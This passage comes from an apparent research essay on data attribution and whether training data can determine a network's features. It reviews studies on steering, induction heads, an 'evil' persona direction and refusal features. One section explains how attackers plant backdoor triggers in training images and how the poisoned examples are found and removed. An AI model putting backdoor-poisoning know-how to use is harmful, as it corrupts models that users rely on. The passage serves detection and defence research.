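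Rosser then tested whether atoms could change the model's behaviour by adding five of them to its parameters or subtracting them. An atom for bulleted lists raised the frequency of such lists from 33% to 94% in one direction and lowered it to 0% in the other. An atom for asking the user to supply missing input lowered the frequency of that behaviour from 50% to 0%, but raised it only to 55%. Coherence didn't predict the size of these effects, since the bulleted-list atom had a coherence of just 0.103.

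The rise to 94% is good evidence that the atom affects lists. The falls to zero are weaker evidence, because a large enough change to the parameters can disrupt many behaviours, and the model lost coherence at the largest settings for the yes-or-no atom. Rosser's main experiments did not compare the atoms with random directions of the same size. They also did not repeat the decomposition with a different seed for either the fine-tuning or the dictionary, so they don't show whether the same atoms would appear again.

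Even a repeatable steering effect wouldn't single out one basis. If one direction promotes arithmetic and another promotes lists, their sum probably promotes both and would pass a steering test too. Steering also doesn't test the claim about data. Testing that would require deleting the 100 or so examples that use an atom, fine-tuning again, and checking whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after deleting other examples.

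### Defining a feature by its training examples

One can also define features through the training data, rather than search for directions. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They wanted to find training examples that an attacker had altered to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose.

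They define a feature as any function that returns 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for the rest, such as whether a photograph contains cat ears. Its support is the set of training examples for which the function returns 1. Its output function, g(k), is the model's average result on an example with the feature when exactly k other examples with it are in the training data. The average is over many random training subsets. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

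strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose a model recognizes a rare breed of dog 10% of the time with no training photographs of it, 60% with one, 90% with two and 95% with three. The feature's strength, which is the gain from adding one photograph to the k already in the training data, is then 50 percentage points at k = 0, 30 at k = 1 and 5 at k = 2. A feature's strength can therefore fall as the training data includes more examples of it.

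Subset size had a practical effect in one of the eight settings that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, where 5% of the training images carried the planted pattern. When they trained models on random halves of the data, the pattern's strength was close to zero, because over a thousand copies remained and one more added almost nothing. Their estimate separated altered images from ordinary ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 60.9 on a scale where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100. With random subsets of 30%, the score rose to 99.3. Like other scores that average over subsets, a pattern's strength depends by definition on the size of the subsets.

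The definition specifies precisely what it means for a group of examples to teach a feature, but it doesn't supply the list of features. Every subset of distinct training inputs is the support of some function, so every such subset counts as a feature with a measurable strength. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one would limit the functions to some class of valid ones, but choosing that class is much the same problem as deciding which features are real.

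Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that nothing in the data alone distinguishes a planted feature from a natural one. In ImageNet, for example, tennis balls predict one class so reliably that adding one to another photograph can change the model's answer, although nobody planted that pattern. Calling a feature planted therefore requires an added assumption about the data or the attack. They assume that the planted feature is stronger than any other with the same number of examples. They prove that, if this holds and a linear datamodel is accurate enough, the altered examples are the only solution to a certain optimization problem. In practice they used an approximate version, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Accuracy on test images with the planted pattern was then 83% to 85% in all eight settings. Before the removal, it had been as low as 11%.

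Training data can determine one feature uniquely once someone specifies what distinguishes it from other features. Strength is a sensible criterion for planted patterns because an attacker needs a pattern that works. There is no similar reason to think that all of a network's ordinary features are the strongest of their size.

### Changing the data to change a circuit

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the orthogonality rule and test it by retraining. They calculate how a model's internal parts respond to a change in the data, then reverse the calculation to find a data change that would produce a chosen internal effect.

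Their main experiment used a language model with two layers and 3 million parameters. Its parts were 16 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they measured how much the loss rises on average when only that head's parameters vary around their trained values. Then they estimated how this quantity would respond if each token in the training text had slightly more weight. The estimate is a covariance over sampled parameters, as in the Bayesian influence function. With the responses in a matrix χ,

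change in the heads = χ × change in the data

The smallest change in the data that produces a desired change in the heads is then

change in the data = χ⁺ × desired change in the heads

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that don't have one. The singular value decomposition of χ pairs each pattern in the data with a pattern across the heads.

The second of these pairs connected repeated text with the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Wang and Murfet trained new models in which tokens that scored strongly on this data pattern had zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, with four models for each setting. The circuit hardly formed with zero weight and formed sooner with extra weight. Models with four times the weight often had three induction heads, while ordinary models typically had one.

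This prediction about retraining succeeded, and Gradient Atoms has no equivalent, but it is less clear that the decomposition found the circuit itself. Wang and Murfet explain that the data pattern is a difference between two patterns, repeated text and word endings, and that its partner contrasts the induction circuit with the rest of the model. The worked example has a similar contrast between arithmetic and lists. There is no obvious reason for circuits to be at right angles, especially if they share heads. Putting all the heads' scores on the same scale also made the link to induction clearer, so the result depends partly on units. Changing the weights had side effects, including on how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

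Some of this work starts from categories that people chose. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that the natural patterns in a dataset are not known in advance, so researchers may average the responses over tokens with an interpretable property, such as spaces or the starts of words. The paper also provides some independent support for the view that training data can fix the set of features. According to Wang and Murfet, it found that half of the groups of tokens with similar responses in one small model matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger one. Agreement between a data-based method and an activation-based one is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method, although the two methods could both be picking up obvious categories of text.

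Wang and Murfet's second experiment shows that a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason. They trained small models to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well, one requiring proper nesting and the other only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They predicted which training examples would make each rule harder to learn, meaning that fewer nearby parameter settings would implement it. Then they added similar examples and trained 100 models on each dataset. Models that had learned nesting did well on a separate test that models that only counted brackets failed.

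| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.0% |
| With almost nested sequences | Make nesting harder | 0.4% |
| With almost equal sequences | Make counting harder | 49.7% |

Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction. As intended, the almost nested sequences made nesting harder and left counting about the same. The almost equal sequences were meant to make counting harder, but they made both rules easier, especially nesting. Checking only the models' behaviour would have seemed to confirm the explanation in both cases.

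### From a given feature to its data

Other methods avoid the problem of finding features by starting with one and asking which data produced it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, choose a direction v in a model's activations to represent a concept, such as an "evil" persona. They then use the influence-function formula with the activation a along that direction as the behaviour:

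score of example z = ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered the model's evil score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. On a set of real conversations, the best results came from a much faster approximation, the dot product of v with an example's activations. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the full dataset, and the model followed instructions equally well.

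The direction is therefore useful, but the method can't show that it is a true feature, because the formula ranks documents for any direction. The formula is also linear in v, so a document's score for v₁ + v₂ is the sum of its scores for v₁ and v₂. Suppose three documents score 3, 0 and 2 for one feature and 0, 3 and 2 for another. If a dictionary has merged the two features, the documents score 3, 3 and 4. The third document then ranks first, although it ranks first for neither feature alone, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the merged ranking.

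Kowal and colleagues also group the training examples by which sparse-autoencoder features they activate, and add up each group's influence. The autoencoder came from Gemma, a different model from the Qwen model they were studying. They chose it for convenience and don't claim it groups the data in the best way. Its groups can help people interpret the results, but their boundaries don't come from what Qwen learned.

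In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) start from attention heads, which the architecture fixes in advance, so the number of heads can't vary between training runs as the features in a dictionary can. They limit the influence function for each head to that head's own parameters. To measure an induction head, they give the model artificial sequences with repeated parts and record how strongly the head promotes the correct next token.

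They tested the scores on four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when the heads form. Cancelling the gradients of the most influential examples from that period, about 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect, and adding examples matched for repeated phrases had less effect than adding the influential ones. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer code, tables and strings of meaningless characters.

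Yet the models ended up with similar induction scores with or without the influential 10% of examples. Induction heads even continued to develop when Chen and colleagues cancelled the gradients of a random 95% of examples. They conclude that the influential examples mainly affect how fast a head forms, and that the head itself is a product of the training data as a whole.

Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that a single head is the wrong unit. The most influential examples for one induction head overlapped heavily with those for the others, and changing one head's examples affected the others too. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, as if one had taken over from another. The model seems to learn from the data to continue repeated patterns, and which heads do this is partly incidental. This supports the hope that training data can fix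 the set of features, because the shared examples reveal a grouping that a list of heads doesn't show. But Chen and colleagues had already identified the induction heads by testing what each head did, so attribution confirmed a known grouping.

Examples selected for an attention head had less effect on training when the head's function was measured only by where it attended, and not also by whether it promoted the right token. The results for sparse-autoencoder features are only illustrations, such as a feature whose top examples contain mathematical notation, and were not checked by retraining.

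*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) depends most directly on the feature basis. Habibi et al. studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. From a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from those features. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step and calculated how the formula's weights would change because of changes in the features' activations or in the tendency to refuse.

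The formula describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would give 68.0%. Its margin over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. Its weights are also hard to interpret individually. In most versions, a feature for general requests had the largest positive weight, which would suggest that it promotes refusal, even though its own correlation with refusal was negative. Habibi and colleagues think this weight offsets the other features' negative weights. If so, adding or removing other features could change it, even if the model stayed the same.

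Even with the features fixed, the most important ones varied with the evaluation prompts. Habibi and colleagues fitted the formula to three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, using the same model and autoencoder, and compared the five features with the largest weights. Any two lists shared two to four features (an overlap of 0.25 to 0.67). Retraining the model or the autoencoder with a new seed could add more variation. The signs of the weights were more stable, agreeing for 77% to 80% of features, and larger samples gave more stable results.

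Habibi and colleagues also used the scores, together with human judgement, to remove 34 fine-tuning examples that affected the wrong features. Accuracy on 200 test prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a gain of nine prompts. All 34 examples had taught the model to refuse, so removing any 34 refusals might also have made it refuse fewer harmless requests. They acknowledge that they used only one seed and did not compare the result with removing a matched random set of examples.

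### Earning a place by prediction

The best reply for those who hope training data can fix the set of features is to give up the claim that influence scores alone determine it. They could instead justify a basis by showing that it predicts what happens when the data change. The induction experiments are encouraging here. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model, then generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to training raised the induction score in all four model sizes by 10% to 16%, so they had found something about the data that carried over to new text and other models.

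But every basis of the same subspace makes the same predictions as long as effects add up, so a test has to use changes large enough that they don't. This would happen with the three examples that teach arithmetic and lists if the model kept a skill exactly when the remaining examples taught it a total of at least 2. With all three examples, each skill has a total of 3. Deleting example 1 would lower arithmetic to 1 and leave lists at 3, so the model would lose arithmetic and keep lists. In this basis, one threshold for each feature would predict the result of every possible deletion.

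In the other basis, deleting any single example lowers the total for the general skill from 6 to 4. Whether arithmetic survives depends on the sum of the general and contrast totals, and no separate thresholds for the two can predict every case. If real networks gain and lose skills in this way, large deletions could provide evidence for one basis over another that fits the influence scores equally well. The choice would then depend on how the model behaves, not only on a researcher's preference for sparse descriptions.

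A convincing test would compare several rival bases:

- the proposed features
- other axes for the same subspace
- features from a sparse autoencoder
- groups of examples that share keywords

Each set of features would have the same number of features and the same kind of prediction rule, such as one response curve per feature, similar to Khaddaj and colleagues' output function. Researchers would fit the curves using small changes to the data, then predict the effects of deleting or doubling whole groups of examples, including side effects on queries that weren't used to find the features. They would then retrain with several new seeds and compare the results with those from random deletions of the same size.

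The proposed basis would pass if it predicted these results clearly better than other axes for the same subspace, and if features found from a different seed passed the same test. Researchers should also measure the internal change that was supposed to produce each effect, because the bracket experiment shows that behaviour can match the prediction even when the explanation is wrong. None of the experiments described here compares rival bases in this way. They mostly show that one chosen direction, head or group of examples does better than random data or another attribution method.

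Several bases might pass at different levels of detail. One feature for grammar correction could predict the effect of deleting all the grammar examples, while three narrower ones could better predict the effect of deleting only some of them. But if different axes for the same subspace predicted large changes equally well, we would have no reason from the data to prefer one set of axes.
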